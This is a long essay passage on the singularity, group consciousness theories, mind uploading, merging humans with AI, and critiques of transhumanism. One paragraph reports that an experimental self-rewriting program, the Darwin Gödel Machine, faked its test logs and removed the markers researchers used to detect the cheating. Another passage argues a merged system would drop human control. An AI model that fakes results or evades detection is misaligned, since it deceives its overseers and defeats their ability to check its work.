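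Block himself gives a reason to doubt the simple rule that a conscious whole cannot have conscious parts. He imagines settlers in a region where tiny people fly spaceships that behave exactly like electrons, protons and other elementary particles, and that together form what seem to be ordinary oxygen and carbon. After a few years of eating and breathing this matter, the settlers have bodies made mostly of these ships. Block thinks they would still feel pain, because their brain chemistry would work in the same way.

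### Why integrated information favours the parts

List bases his case against group consciousness on integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to the theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts depend on one another. To measure this, we divide the system into two parts, A and B, and ask how much B affects A. We fix the state of A, set B at random, and see how uncertain A's next state becomes:

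EI(B→A) = *H*(*Y*_A | *X*_A)

Here *X*_A is the present state of A, *Y*_A is its next state, and *H* is the uncertainty in bits. We do the same in the other direction and add the two results. We then find the division with the lowest total relative to the size of its smaller part. The total for that division is the system's Φ (phi), in the simplified version that List uses.

For example, suppose two switches copy each other's position at every step. Each adds one bit of uncertainty to the other, so Φ is 2. If we take two such pairs with no link between them, each pair still has a Φ of 2, but the four switches together have a Φ of 0, because we can separate the pairs without losing anything.

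List thinks organisations are more like the two pairs than like a brain, because their departments do much of their work independently. If some board members began to vote at random, the others could still keep the meeting in order. Most of the thinking also happens inside individual heads. He concludes that a group's Φ is above zero but far below a mouse's.

Tononi's exclusion postulate would also rule out group consciousness, even if the group's Φ were high, as long as each person's brain had a higher Φ. Under this postulate, when one system is inside another, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious, so the people would be conscious and the group would not. Tononi defends the postulate by Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need, and by arguing that it seems absurd for two people in conversation to form a third mind.

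For the whole to have a higher Φ than any single brain, the links between people would have to connect it more strongly at its weakest point than any single brain is connected at its own. For example, if we rewire the four switches into a ring, so that each copies a switch from the other pair, every division cuts at least two links. The whole then has a Φ of 2 and no smaller set of switches has more than 1, but the original pairs no longer have any internal links.

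People and machines are very far from becoming one conscious mind. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a brain. If each carries 10 bits a second, Zheng and Meister's figure for a cortical neuron, together they carry about 2 billion bits a second, while a person's behaviour conveys about 10. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Φ measures how much the parts of a system depend on each other, not how much information passes between them. Adding machines would not necessarily help, because a system whose signals travel in only one direction can have a Φ of zero.

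If the whole did have a higher Φ than its members, they would stop being conscious. Schwitzgebel finds this hard to believe. He argues that in a large enough election with enough questions on the ballot, one extra postal vote could raise the country's Φ above that of its voters. They would all lose consciousness at once but keep talking and behaving as before.

The theory is controversial. It fits evidence that the brain's response to a magnetic pulse becomes simpler or more local when people lose consciousness. But the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that does only mechanical arithmetic and would have a very high Φ. List points out that his own argument needs only the weaker claim that consciousness requires a high Φ, which Aaronson's example would not refute. *What it might be like to be a group agent* objects that groups could in principle become integrated enough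 to be conscious, although their experience would probably be very different from their members'. List allows for a science-fiction group of this kind, so the disagreement is mainly about how much future groups might differ from present ones.

### What a global workspace would need

The psychologist Bernard Baars developed global workspace theory in the 1980s. In his account, the brain has many specialised processes that work separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. When you hear your name across a noisy room, for instance, you can turn your head, remember who is speaking and answer.

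A conscious network would need specialised members and a shared channel too small to carry everything at once, so that items compete for it. The winning item would have to reach the whole network and affect what its members did next. A company comes fairly close to meeting these conditions when its directors agree on one urgent problem and then redirect all their staff.

The internet carries billions of messages at once and shows each user something different, so it mostly does not act as a workspace. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users does not provide one either if it keeps their conversations separate. Faster connections would not change this. But news of a pandemic reaches nearly everyone and changes what they do, so humanity may have something like a workspace for a few weeks at a time.

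List agrees that global workspace theory permits group consciousness, but he doubts that it explains experience. A workspace would make information available throughout a network, so the network would be aware of it in the sense that the FBI is aware of evidence. Chalmers objected that the theory doesn't explain why anyone should also feel something. Unlike integrated information theory, global workspace theory has no rule that would make a conscious group's members unconscious.

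### Would the original person survive?

Vikoulov expects people to enter the network by replacing their neurons gradually. Chalmers considered a similar case in his 2010 paper on the singularity. Surgeons replace 1% of a brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same work, and after 100 months no neurons are left. The patient never notices a change, and it would be strange if the person disappeared in month 37 rather than month 36. Our bodies also replace much of their matter over the years, and we do not think this kills us.

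In 1995, Chalmers published an argument against Block that supports the view that the patient stays conscious too. In *Ep. 222* of their philosophy podcast, Linsenmayer, Alwan and colleagues summarise it as asking what a creature halfway between you and a simulation that feels nothing would experience. If experience faded during the replacement, a patient with half their neurons left would have only faint experiences but would insist that they were as vivid as ever. If it stopped suddenly, replacing a single neuron would have been enough to end it. Chalmers found both possibilities implausible and concluded that experience would continue.

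These are good arguments if the artificial parts do everything that matters. Replacing the parts slowly proves little by itself, because someone could change a novel into a cookery book one letter at a time. According to integrated information theory, Φ depends on the physical wiring, so artificial neurons connected like the old ones might preserve it, while a program that simulated the same brain on an ordinary computer might not. The patient could then stay conscious through the operation but lose consciousness when a simulation in a data centre replaced the artificial neurons, with no change in behaviour.

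Copying also raises the problem of whether the copy is the same person. Suppose a machine scans a woman's brain without harming it and starts an exact digital copy. The copy is sure that it is her and seems to remember her childhood, though Block notes that even a cell-for-cell duplicate would not really remember the original person's past, because it was not there. The woman is still sitting in the chair. If she died a minute later, it is hard to see how her death could turn the copy into her. If the machine had made two copies, they could not both be her, since they would be two different people.

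Gradual replacement could also raise this problem, even though there is only one patient at every stage, because surgeons could keep the neurons they removed and reassemble them into a brain. That brain would have the original matter, while the patient would have the unbroken history. The patient is the original if being the same person depends on an unbroken history, but both have an equal claim if it depends on organisation alone.

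The philosopher Derek Parfit held that survival matters less than we think, and that it is enough for someone to continue our memories and character. Schwitzgebel imagines squid-like beings who reached a similar view. Their brains are spread through detachable limbs, and after they began exchanging limbs, they had to rethink marriage and team sports. People who shared Parfit's view might accept a copy of themselves as good enough. Schneider, who expects people to become part of a global brain, is highly critical of claims about uploading.

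### One being or a society of beings?

Turchin, Heylighen and Joslyn left open whether integrated people would become an individual or a society. On the Principia Cybernetica Web, they called the first a "meta-being" and the second a "super-being". One test is what happens when a member burns a hand. The group is a society if that person feels pain and the others receive a message about it, or if each member feels a separate pain. It would be one being only if there were a single pain that belonged to the whole. If minds could merge and separate, as Vinge imagined, the answer might change from hour to hour.

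The three collaborators expected the whole to survive the death of any biological part, and saw this as a way for each person to become immortal. A person would become immortal this way only if their own experience continued in the whole. A company that outlives its founder does not make the founder immortal. The collaborators also compared people to genes, which last for millions of years while changing. But a gene survives as long as any copy of it does, whichever copy is the original. Whether a person could survive as a copy is disputed.

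### Which theories allow a Syntellect?

For people to gain what Vikoulov promises, the whole has to be conscious and they have to remain conscious within it.

| Theory | Would the whole be conscious? | Could its members stay conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Extended mind | Not addressed | Yes |
| Group agency | Not implied | Yes |
| Schwitzgebel's materialism | Probably, if organised like the United States | Yes |
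| Global workspace | If it had a shared workspace, though this may not produce feeling | Yes |
| Integrated information | Only if it was more integrated than any member | No |

Vikoulov also believes that consciousness is fundamental. List considers the related view that all information processing involves some experience, but that view would not explain how billions of separate experiences become one.

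Schwitzgebel's argument supports Vikoulov's idea of a conscious whole with conscious members, but it makes the Syntellect much less momentous. If the United States is already conscious, its citizens have been part of a larger mind all their lives without noticing it or becoming immortal. Global workspace theory fits Vikoulov's hopes better, but it requires a particular organisation, not just more connections or greater complexity.

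Integrated information theory comes closest to predicting the sudden change that Vikoulov describes. The change would occur when the Φ of the whole rose above that of every person in it, and researchers could in principle calculate that point in advance. But the theory also implies that the people would stop experiencing anything at that moment.

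## Would merging with machines be safer than being surpassed by them?

Whether or not people and machines could become one mind, some leading technologists recommend merging with AI as a way to survive it.

### The case for merging

In 2015 Elon Musk told the blog Wait But Why that people should not build superintelligent AI. By 2017 he had decided that his warnings were having no effect. In Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, he described the dangers of an AI that nobody can control and of a small group monopolising AI. He proposed to address the second danger by spreading the power widely, arguing that Superman would be no threat if everyone else also came from Krypton.

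Neuralink, which Musk founded in 2016, is part of this plan. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, its long-term aim is "symbiosis with artificial intelligence", so that governments and large corporations do not have intelligence to themselves. In *Wiring the Brain for AI*, Musk says that even a benign AI would leave people behind, while a fast interface would let them "go along for the ride". *AI as IA* (2025) treats this as the standard argument for enhancement, that people will become obsolete unless they merge with AI.

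Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was more concerned about conflict. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, he argued that two species that both want to dominate the planet will fight over it, so people and AI should become one team. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". *The Merge is a Business Plan* (dataojitori, 2026) recounts that OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, Altman's own brain-interface company, in January 2026. The company started with $252 million, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*. Vikoulov's reason for merging is similar, since a contest of "us" against "them" would make no sense within his Syntellect.

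The shared argument has four premises:

1. Superhuman AI is coming, and nobody can stop it.
2. If it is separate from people, its goals may conflict with theirs, and it would win.
3. People can join with AI closely enough, and soon enough, to be part of the superhuman system.
4. People who are part of a system help to steer it, so its goals stay partly theirs.

The argument needs its first premise, Vinge's claim about competition, because if people could slow AI down, they would have another choice besides merging and being surpassed. Altman's essay leaves room for that choice. He thought that probably nobody could stop the process, but that handling it well would require worldwide coordination. Countries able to coordinate a merger of people and machines could presumably also agree to slow AI down.

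### Would union end the conflict?

Altman wanted a team whose members all care about one another's well-being. Alignment researchers are already trying to make AI care about people, and if they succeed, a separate AI would be safe too. If they fail, an implant would connect people's brains to an AI that does not care about them, and the connection would not give it their goals. Wait But Why warns that a hacker who could write to someone's brain might change their vote without their noticing, and a hostile AI could do the same.

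Musk's version avoids part of this problem, because the AI would be an extension of each person and would not need goals of its own. But it would protect people from a monopoly only if they controlled their own extensions. If the artificial part of someone's mind ran in a company's data centre, the company could alter it or switch it off.

Altman himself seems to want a more limited connection. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* quotes him saying he "would definitely not sew something to" his brain. He would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond, and suggested that the link might be "read-only". Such a link would be safer because it could not put thoughts in his head. But ChatGPT would answer his thoughts much as it answers typed questions, and would remain separate from him.

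### Bostrom's doubts about brain interfaces

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that implants would make people superintelligent. One was the medical risk, since surgery can cause infection or bleeding, and electrodes can move. A paralysed person may reasonably accept these risks, but a healthy person would need a very large benefit to justify them, and improving a healthy brain is harder than restoring a lost ability.

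He also thought healthy people could get most of the benefits without surgery. The eyes already bring in far more data than people can think about, so a faster link would help only if the parts of the brain that interpret the data improved as well. Almost the whole brain takes part in that interpretation, so the implant would have to replace nearly all of it. Anyone who could build such an implant would already have a human-level AI, and could run it on a computer outside the body.

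An advocate can reply that an adult might learn over several years to use signals from an implant, much as an infant learns to interpret signals from its eyes. Bostrom considered this and asked why the brain could not learn to read the same signals from a screen, without an operation. His objection is strong against implants that only carry information, but weaker against Serruya's proposed module, which would do some of the brain's processing itself. Nobody has yet shown that such a module works.

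*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) defends adding devices or laboratory-grown brain tissue to the brain as a countermeasure to AI. It favors additions over replacements because the brain's limits affect additions less. This reasoning supports Bostrom's point more than it rebuts it, because an addition needs the brain less as it does more of the thinking.

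### Can a slow human part steer a fast machine?

The fourth premise is more plausible than it may seem, because steering takes little information. Hunger is a crude signal, yet it can make a professor stop in the middle of a proof to eat. Similarly, a person's wishes might direct an artificial mind that thinks much faster than the person does. The person would not need to follow each step of its thinking.

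Hunger keeps its influence because the professor cannot remove it and would die without food. The machine part of a merged mind would not depend on the human part in this way. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) argues that as AI improves and the brain stays the same, the brain becomes a bottleneck. The system would eventually remove the brain from control, openly or in effect, because the brain would contribute nothing useful.

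Competition could cause this even if no machine wanted it. Suppose a job takes ten hours, with the machine working for nine and a person spending one checking and deciding. If the machine becomes a hundred times faster, the pair needs about 65 minutes, while a machine doing the whole job would need six. At a thousand times the original speed, the pair still needs about an hour and the machine alone needs 36 seconds. With every improvement, a company that kept the person would lose more time compared with one that used the machine alone.

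Customers might still prefer human decisions, and governments could require them. Either could keep people in control for a long time, and some slower human decisions, such as a judge's verdict, may be worth waiting for. But a law requiring human approval would work just as well if the person and the AI remained separate, so the safety would come from the law rather than the merger.

Vikoulov would avoid the bottleneck by replacing the brain. Citing surveyed experts, Vikoulov writes that people might have brains connected to the cloud by 2030 and that their thinking should be almost entirely non-biological by the end of the 2030s. They would eventually phase out their biological bodies. If people survived that change, they could keep up with AI; otherwise, something with their memories would have surpassed them. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly objects that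 Altman's best case would itself mean the disappearance of humanity. Someone who thinks a person can survive as software would reject this description, but would still have to persuade everyone else before asking them to take part.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. It says that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but perhaps more because these systems need people in order to function. Labour has received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and workers spend that money on things they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they have reasons to educate people and give them rights.

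If AI does the work, those reasons weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Sharing out the wealth from AI through the state would help people pay for things, but it would also make them dependent on a government that no longer needed their taxes. People might remain comfortable while losing the ability to change anything. In the worse case, AI companies could outbid people for land and energy, and people might struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

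An advocate of merging can use this argument too. If people lose influence because nobody needs them, making them more capable might keep them needed. But Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who keep people involved, and merged people would face the same pressure once the human part stopped adding value. Altman's essay also illustrates the risk. As evidence that the merge had already begun, it said that phones tell us what to do and social media feeds determine how we feel. In both examples, people join a system and lose influence over it.

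In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that all the feedback in the account makes matters worse. He thinks it leaves out resistance, although people have often organised against technologies they disliked. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of an invention opening a door that people must decide to go through. Local campaigns that stopped American data centres in early 2026 support his objection. Kulveit and colleagues did consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make resistance harder to organise.

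Jedlička's "social singularity" is a social upheaval that begins before superhuman AI exists, because people expect it. The prospect of merging with machines could cause one, since people who believed a small group was about to become superhuman might try to stop that group by force, even if the technology would never have worked.

The advocates' best reply is that merging only has to be safer than the alternative. Hyperdimensional doubts that people can keep their grasp on the world without closer ties to machines, and even a small share of control would be better than none. But merging can leave people worse off than staying separate, because it gives the system access to their brains. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI delegates that represent people's interests and can keep up with faster competitors, which would offer part of the same benefit without surgery. If the delegates proved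 untrustworthy, people could at least try to dismiss them.

### Which would come first?

Merging can protect people only if it arrives before superhuman AI, or soon enough afterwards that people still have a choice. Musk chose brain interfaces over genetic engineering for this reason, telling Wait But Why that a child takes twenty years to grow up and "We just don’t have that amount of time."

Brain–computer interfaces have taken longer to develop than their promoters expected. *Wiring the Brain for AI* reports that Musk hoped to have implants in paralysed people by the end of 2020. The first patient received one on 28 January 2024, according to Vance, in *The Merge*. In 2017 Musk thought healthy people could use the technology in eight to ten years. That spring, Facebook promised that within two years it would have a cap that could transmit 100 words a minute from the brain, MIT Technology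 Review noted.

| Forecast | Due | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's cap transmits 100 words a minute | 2019 | Facebook dropped the project in 2021 |
| Neuralink implants in paralysed people | End of 2020 | First implant in January 2024 |
| Neuralink usable by healthy people | 2025–2027 | Trials only, in people with disabilities |

In July 2026 Musk told *The Economist* that AI would exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that people would probably not be in control within ten (Garcia, 2026, *Elon Musk on AI*). If the number of Neuralink implants doubled every year from just over 30 in November 2026, it would reach a million in about 2041 and a billion in about 2051. On Musk's forecast, the billionth implant would come about twenty years after AI exceeded the sum of human intelligence. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey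 expects human-level AI around 2050, which would leave just about enough time to reach a billion implants. Ramez Naam told Wait But Why in 2017 that it might be 50 years before people without disabilities began to get implants, and longer before most people did.

Growth might be faster than this, since phones and chatbots spread quickly once they were useful. AI could also speed up the research. But if only a superhuman AI can design a good enough interface, people would have to trust it to build the device meant to protect them from it. The looser merge that Altman mentioned, in which people become close friends with a chatbot, is already possible, but it gives them the least control.

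### Who would merge?

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that enhancing individual people would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind that engineers built from scratch might be kinder than one that still had "fang and talon" at its core.

Language models learned from human writing instead of being built from nothing, and that writing contains plenty of cruelty as well as kindness. Vinge's comparison therefore favours AI less now than it did in 1993. His worry about enhanced people remains. We know roughly what human motives are like, which is a reason to prefer them to unknown ones, but people with great power have often mistreated those without it.

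Musk's Krypton argument requires nearly everyone to take part, but Turchin and Joslyn expected only a small part of humanity to integrate. If 1% of people merged, the other eight billion or more would still be surpassed, by about 80 million superhumans. Even in the best future he could imagine, Vinge hoped only that unaltered people would receive "benign treatment", perhaps with the appearance of being in charge.

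Public health services could offer implants to everyone, as many now do with vaccines. This would make cost less of a barrier, but it would not help people who did not want an implant, and it could increase the pressure on them to accept one.

### Consent, mental privacy and staying out

People can consent to an operation after a doctor explains its risks, but nobody could explain what it is like to think partly with a machine, because nobody has done it. Consent would also be hard to withdraw. Someone who had relied on an artificial memory for ten years might lose much of what they knew when it was switched off, and a device that could alter their thoughts could also alter their wish to keep it. A more ordinary risk is that a device can outlast the company that maintains it, as happened when the main retinal-implant companies failed.

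Several governments now protect the data that such devices collect. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of a former senator who had used its headset. In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to include neural data in its privacy law. Companies there need consent to process neural data, but the definition covers only data that they use, or intend to use, to identify someone. California's law, in force since January 2025, lets people limit how companies use their neural data. It does not cover information inferred from other sources, such as a chatbot's guess about a user's mood based on their typing. Montana and Connecticut have also passed laws on neural data.

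These laws deal mainly with reading the brain. They would do much less to protect someone from a device that changed what they wanted. Consent is also weak protection for a patient who cannot speak without the implant and so has to accept the company's new terms.

They also do little for people who want no implant at all. A doctor may not operate on them against their will, but an employer could still prefer applicants who have one. Kulveit and colleagues expect that people will need AI to take part in some areas of culture, just as most people now need a lawyer to deal with a court. People would be free to refuse an implant only if they could earn a living and use public services without one, and a law about brain data cannot guarantee either.

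## Who took up these ideas, and why do critics call them a religion?

The idea that people must join with machines or fall behind them reached company founders and governments through a small circle of novelists, programmers and philosophers. Many of them first came across the singularity in science fiction. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), travellers who have skipped forward in time find the Earth almost empty and argue about whether an attack or a singularity removed everyone else. Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) follows one family as machines dismantle planets to build computers.

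### From an email list to an institute

In California in the late 1980s, the philosopher Max More and his colleague Tom Morrow launched a journal called *Extropy* and then the Extropy Institute. The anthropologist Farman (2022) explains in *Transhumanism* that they chose the name as the opposite of entropy, the physical tendency towards disorder. The group attracted space enthusiasts and people interested in cryonics, the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Hopes for superhuman intelligence and for escaping death therefore went together from the start. Hanson, Bostrom and Yudkowsky all wrote on the Extropian email list, where Vinge defended his ideas in 1998.

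In 1991 an Extropian called Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the singularity. The word soon came to mean someone who tries to bring it about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the singularity as possible, beneficial, free of mysticism and worth working towards. He also helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year.

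The institute held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford University in 2006 and repeated it most years until 2012. The summits brought researchers and investors together. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting the AI company DeepMind, met the investor Peter Thiel through the 2010 summit, and he became one of their first backers. Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University in 2009 at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley. It is not an accredited university and mainly runs courses for executives and entrepreneurs. Google hired Kurzweil in 2012.

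The cybernetic branch stayed much smaller. Heylighen started a discussion group on the global brain in 1996 and founded the Global Brain Institute at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 2012. It has produced mostly academic papers and seems to have had little influence on the companies that build AI. Goertzel links the two branches because he was an Extropian, wrote about the global brain and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence".

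### Why hope turned to fear

At first Yudkowsky wanted the singularity as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would also be a good one. If so, every day of delay meant more deaths that it could have prevented.

Within about eight months of founding the institute, he began to doubt that assumption. A chess program can become far stronger while its only goal remains winning, and a superintelligence might likewise pursue a worthless goal extremely well. An early singularity would then leave less time to work out which goals to give it. The institute came to fear the singularity and turned to research on what Yudkowsky called "friendly AI". It passed the summits to the more optimistic Singularity University and in 2013 dropped "singularity" from its own name, becoming the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

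By 2023 Yudkowsky was calling for an international ban on advanced AI, enforced by military strikes on data centres that broke it. Others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, still want to develop AI faster. Andreessen believes that people whom AI could save will die if it is delayed, which was once part of Yudkowsky's own reasoning. Brennan points out in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the two men still share several assumptions, such as that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange.

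The warnings also helped start the race to build superhuman AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up work on human-level AI, because he had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Someone who believes superhuman AI is possible and dangerous may decide to stop it, or to build it before someone less careful does.

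### The words reach laboratories and governments

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June, that "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He called the use of AI tools in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and said that "the merge happens slowly". In 1993 these terms belonged to a prediction about the end of the human era, but Altman expects people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes.

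The meaning of "singularity" changed along with the tone. Vinge described it as a wall that hid whatever came after it. Altman claims to have passed the event horizon, yet he still makes forecasts. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve, so no moment stands out as a singularity. His version is hard to prove wrong, because almost any steady progress would fit it. *Thanks For the Memos* thanks him for publishing his thoughts, but objects that he was trying to reassure people when things would go badly by default.

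Fortune (2025) assessed the claim by looking at the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental program that rewrites its own code. The program sometimes faked its test logs. When the researchers tried to stop this, it sometimes removed the markers they were using to detect the cheating. They noticed because they had a complete record of its changes. Fortune concluded that Altman might be right about the event horizon, but that it was still unclear whether the change would be gentle. The experiment is weaker evidence for a takeoff than Fortune's conclusion suggests, because the program could change only the code around a language model, not the model itself.

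By 2026, laboratories were using this language about their own work. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, and in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These statements are easier to check than Altman's essay, because outsiders such as METR can at least try to measure how fast research is progressing.

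The American government adopted the vocabulary on 29 September 2026. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
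- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of it.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the signatories wrote that "it may make sense" to turn the measures into law over time. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

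On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in new official documents, except where the law prevents it. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) notes that the order does not apply to companies, newspapers or the public, although Trump later promised to ban the old term in "everything else".

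For now, "SI" has the same legal definition that "AI" had. The definition, quoted in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), covers a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An email spam filter therefore counts as super intelligence under the order. The president's science adviser has until late November to propose a new definition. In The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos dismisses the new name as "just marketing", and the ethicist Simon Coghlan thinks it exaggerates what current systems can do. Hanson complained in 1998 that "singularity" had come to mean only big changes, and "superintelligence" may be losing its meaning in the same way.

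### The religious reading

In 2008 the science writer John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and repeated the novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds". Many American Protestants expect a rapture, in which Jesus will take the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Stross and Cory Doctorow used the joke as the title of a novel, *The Rapture of the Nerds* (2012).

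The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) makes the comparison in more detail in *Apocalyptic AI*. He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Believers felt alienated from the existing world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected purified bodies in which to live there. He finds all three in popular books on robotics and AI. Their authors are frustrated with the body's limits and look forward to a virtual world, where people will live as copied minds with greater abilities and no need to die.

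The comparison with religion can also include people who fear AI. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes the story "doomers" tell, in which a quasi-magical being arrives amid great upheaval and destroys everyone. Thelot compares their forecasts with the many dates on which people have expected the world to end.

Writers who expect a merged mind often use religious language openly. Teilhard identified the Omega Point with Christ. Turchin and Joslyn thought the decline of traditional religion was harming society, and offered cybernetic immortality to replace the immortality that religions had promised. Vikoulov's name for his fourth stage, "Theogenesis", means the birth of a god.

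None of this settles whether the forecasts are true. An astronomer who warns that a comet will hit the Earth in ten years sounds like a prophet, but others can check the warning by measuring the comet's orbit. Kurzweil answers Horgan in a similar way, saying that he bases his predictions on decades of data about computing. That is a fair defence of his forecasts for computing power, but the data do not cover immortality or a universe that wakes up.

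Brennan objects that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about doing so. If working together for a better world is enough to make a religion, then trade unions and cancer charities are religions too. Geraci's narrower definition would exclude both, because neither promises people new bodies.

Farman thinks calling transhumanism a religion leaves out what is new in it, such as its technologies and its ideas about what a person is. Other anthropologists have found more varied beliefs than Geraci's comparison suggests. Jon Bialecki studied Mormon transhumanists, who welcome the resemblance because their church already teaches that people can become like God. Anya Bernstein studied Russian transhumanists, whose ideas draw on Soviet science and on cosmism, an older Russian movement. She found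 them more concerned with family and community than American transhumanists are. If these hopes also developed in Russia, American Protestantism cannot be their only source.

The religious reading is most useful for explaining why certain beliefs go together. People who expect faster computers often also expect doctors to defeat death in the same decades, though the first does not imply the second. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge suggested in 1985 that people turned to gods for things that nobody else could provide, such as eternal life. Their theory is unproven, but it would explain why some people who stop believing in gods expect engineers to provide the same things.

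### Do the dates fall within the forecaster's lifetime?

If hope influences the forecasts, forecasters should tend to predict dates just soon enough for them to live to see. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named this pattern the Maes–Garreau law after two people who had noticed it.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Latest date | Age at the end of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | 84 |
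| Vernor Vinge | Superhuman intelligence | 2030 | 86 |
| Ray Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 | 97 |
| Heinz von Foerster | Infinite population | 2026 | 115 |

The first two dates fit the pattern well. Good thought his machine would more likely than not appear in the twentieth century, but he died in 2009 without seeing it. Vinge died in 2024. Von Foerster's date fell long after he was likely to have died, but he was not hoping for the event. Four well-known forecasters are too few to prove anything, especially since people may remember their predictions because the dates were exciting.

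Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala ran a larger test in 2012. They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, which the Singularity Institute had helped to collect, and compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 dates fell within five years of it, so they found no support for the law. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Most people under 60 can expect to live that long, so a habit of answering "about twenty years" would put many dates within the forecaster's lifetime even if fear of death played no part.

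When Kurzweil published his prediction that the singularity would come in 2045, he was 57, and an American man of that age could expect to live to about 80. He expects to be alive in 2045, at 97, because he also predicts that medicine will soon lengthen lives faster than people age, and he takes dozens of supplements a day to survive until it does. If hope has influenced his forecasts, it more likely influenced the one about medicine than the one about AI.

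### "TESCREAL" and the political criticism

The philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The letters stand for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism here means Goertzel's plan for people to merge with technology and spread through space. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future.

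In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that the race to build human-level AI depends on a shared vision of immortality and a civilisation among the stars, as well as on companies' desire for profit. Torres calls this vision a secular religion, and argues that both "doomers" and people who want to accelerate AI hold it.

Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper traces the vision to the eugenics movement, which tried to improve the human species by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, whose 1957 essay gave transhumanism its name, led the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Torres also found a racist email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropian list. Bostrom has apologised, but Torres considers the apology inadequate. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, argues that the prejudices of eugenicists survive in the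 movement to build human-level AI, and that talk of "safety" helps companies avoid accountability.

Other critics focus on who would benefit. Farman describes a movement that is mostly white and male and favours free markets, with close links to the American military. He argues that transhumanists have little to say about inequality because they hope to improve life by rearranging molecules, whereas Enlightenment thinkers hoped to do it by rearranging society. He also notes that Bostrom counted it as a disaster for humanity if people survived but never became posthuman. Ali (2019) goes further and treats fears of an AI apocalypse as part of a long history of racial domination, though this is a claim about motives and would be hard to test.

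Brennan thinks the acronym helps outsiders notice assumptions that Silicon Valley takes for granted, but denies that it names a single ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Globaia also warns, in its summary of the paper, that not everyone linked to these ideologies holds all of the views. *Against TESCREALISM* objects that anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones.

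The argument from eugenics has a similar weakness. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were eugenicists, but correlation is still sound mathematics. The history is a good reason to watch for old prejudices about intelligence, but it doesn't show whether machines will surpass people.

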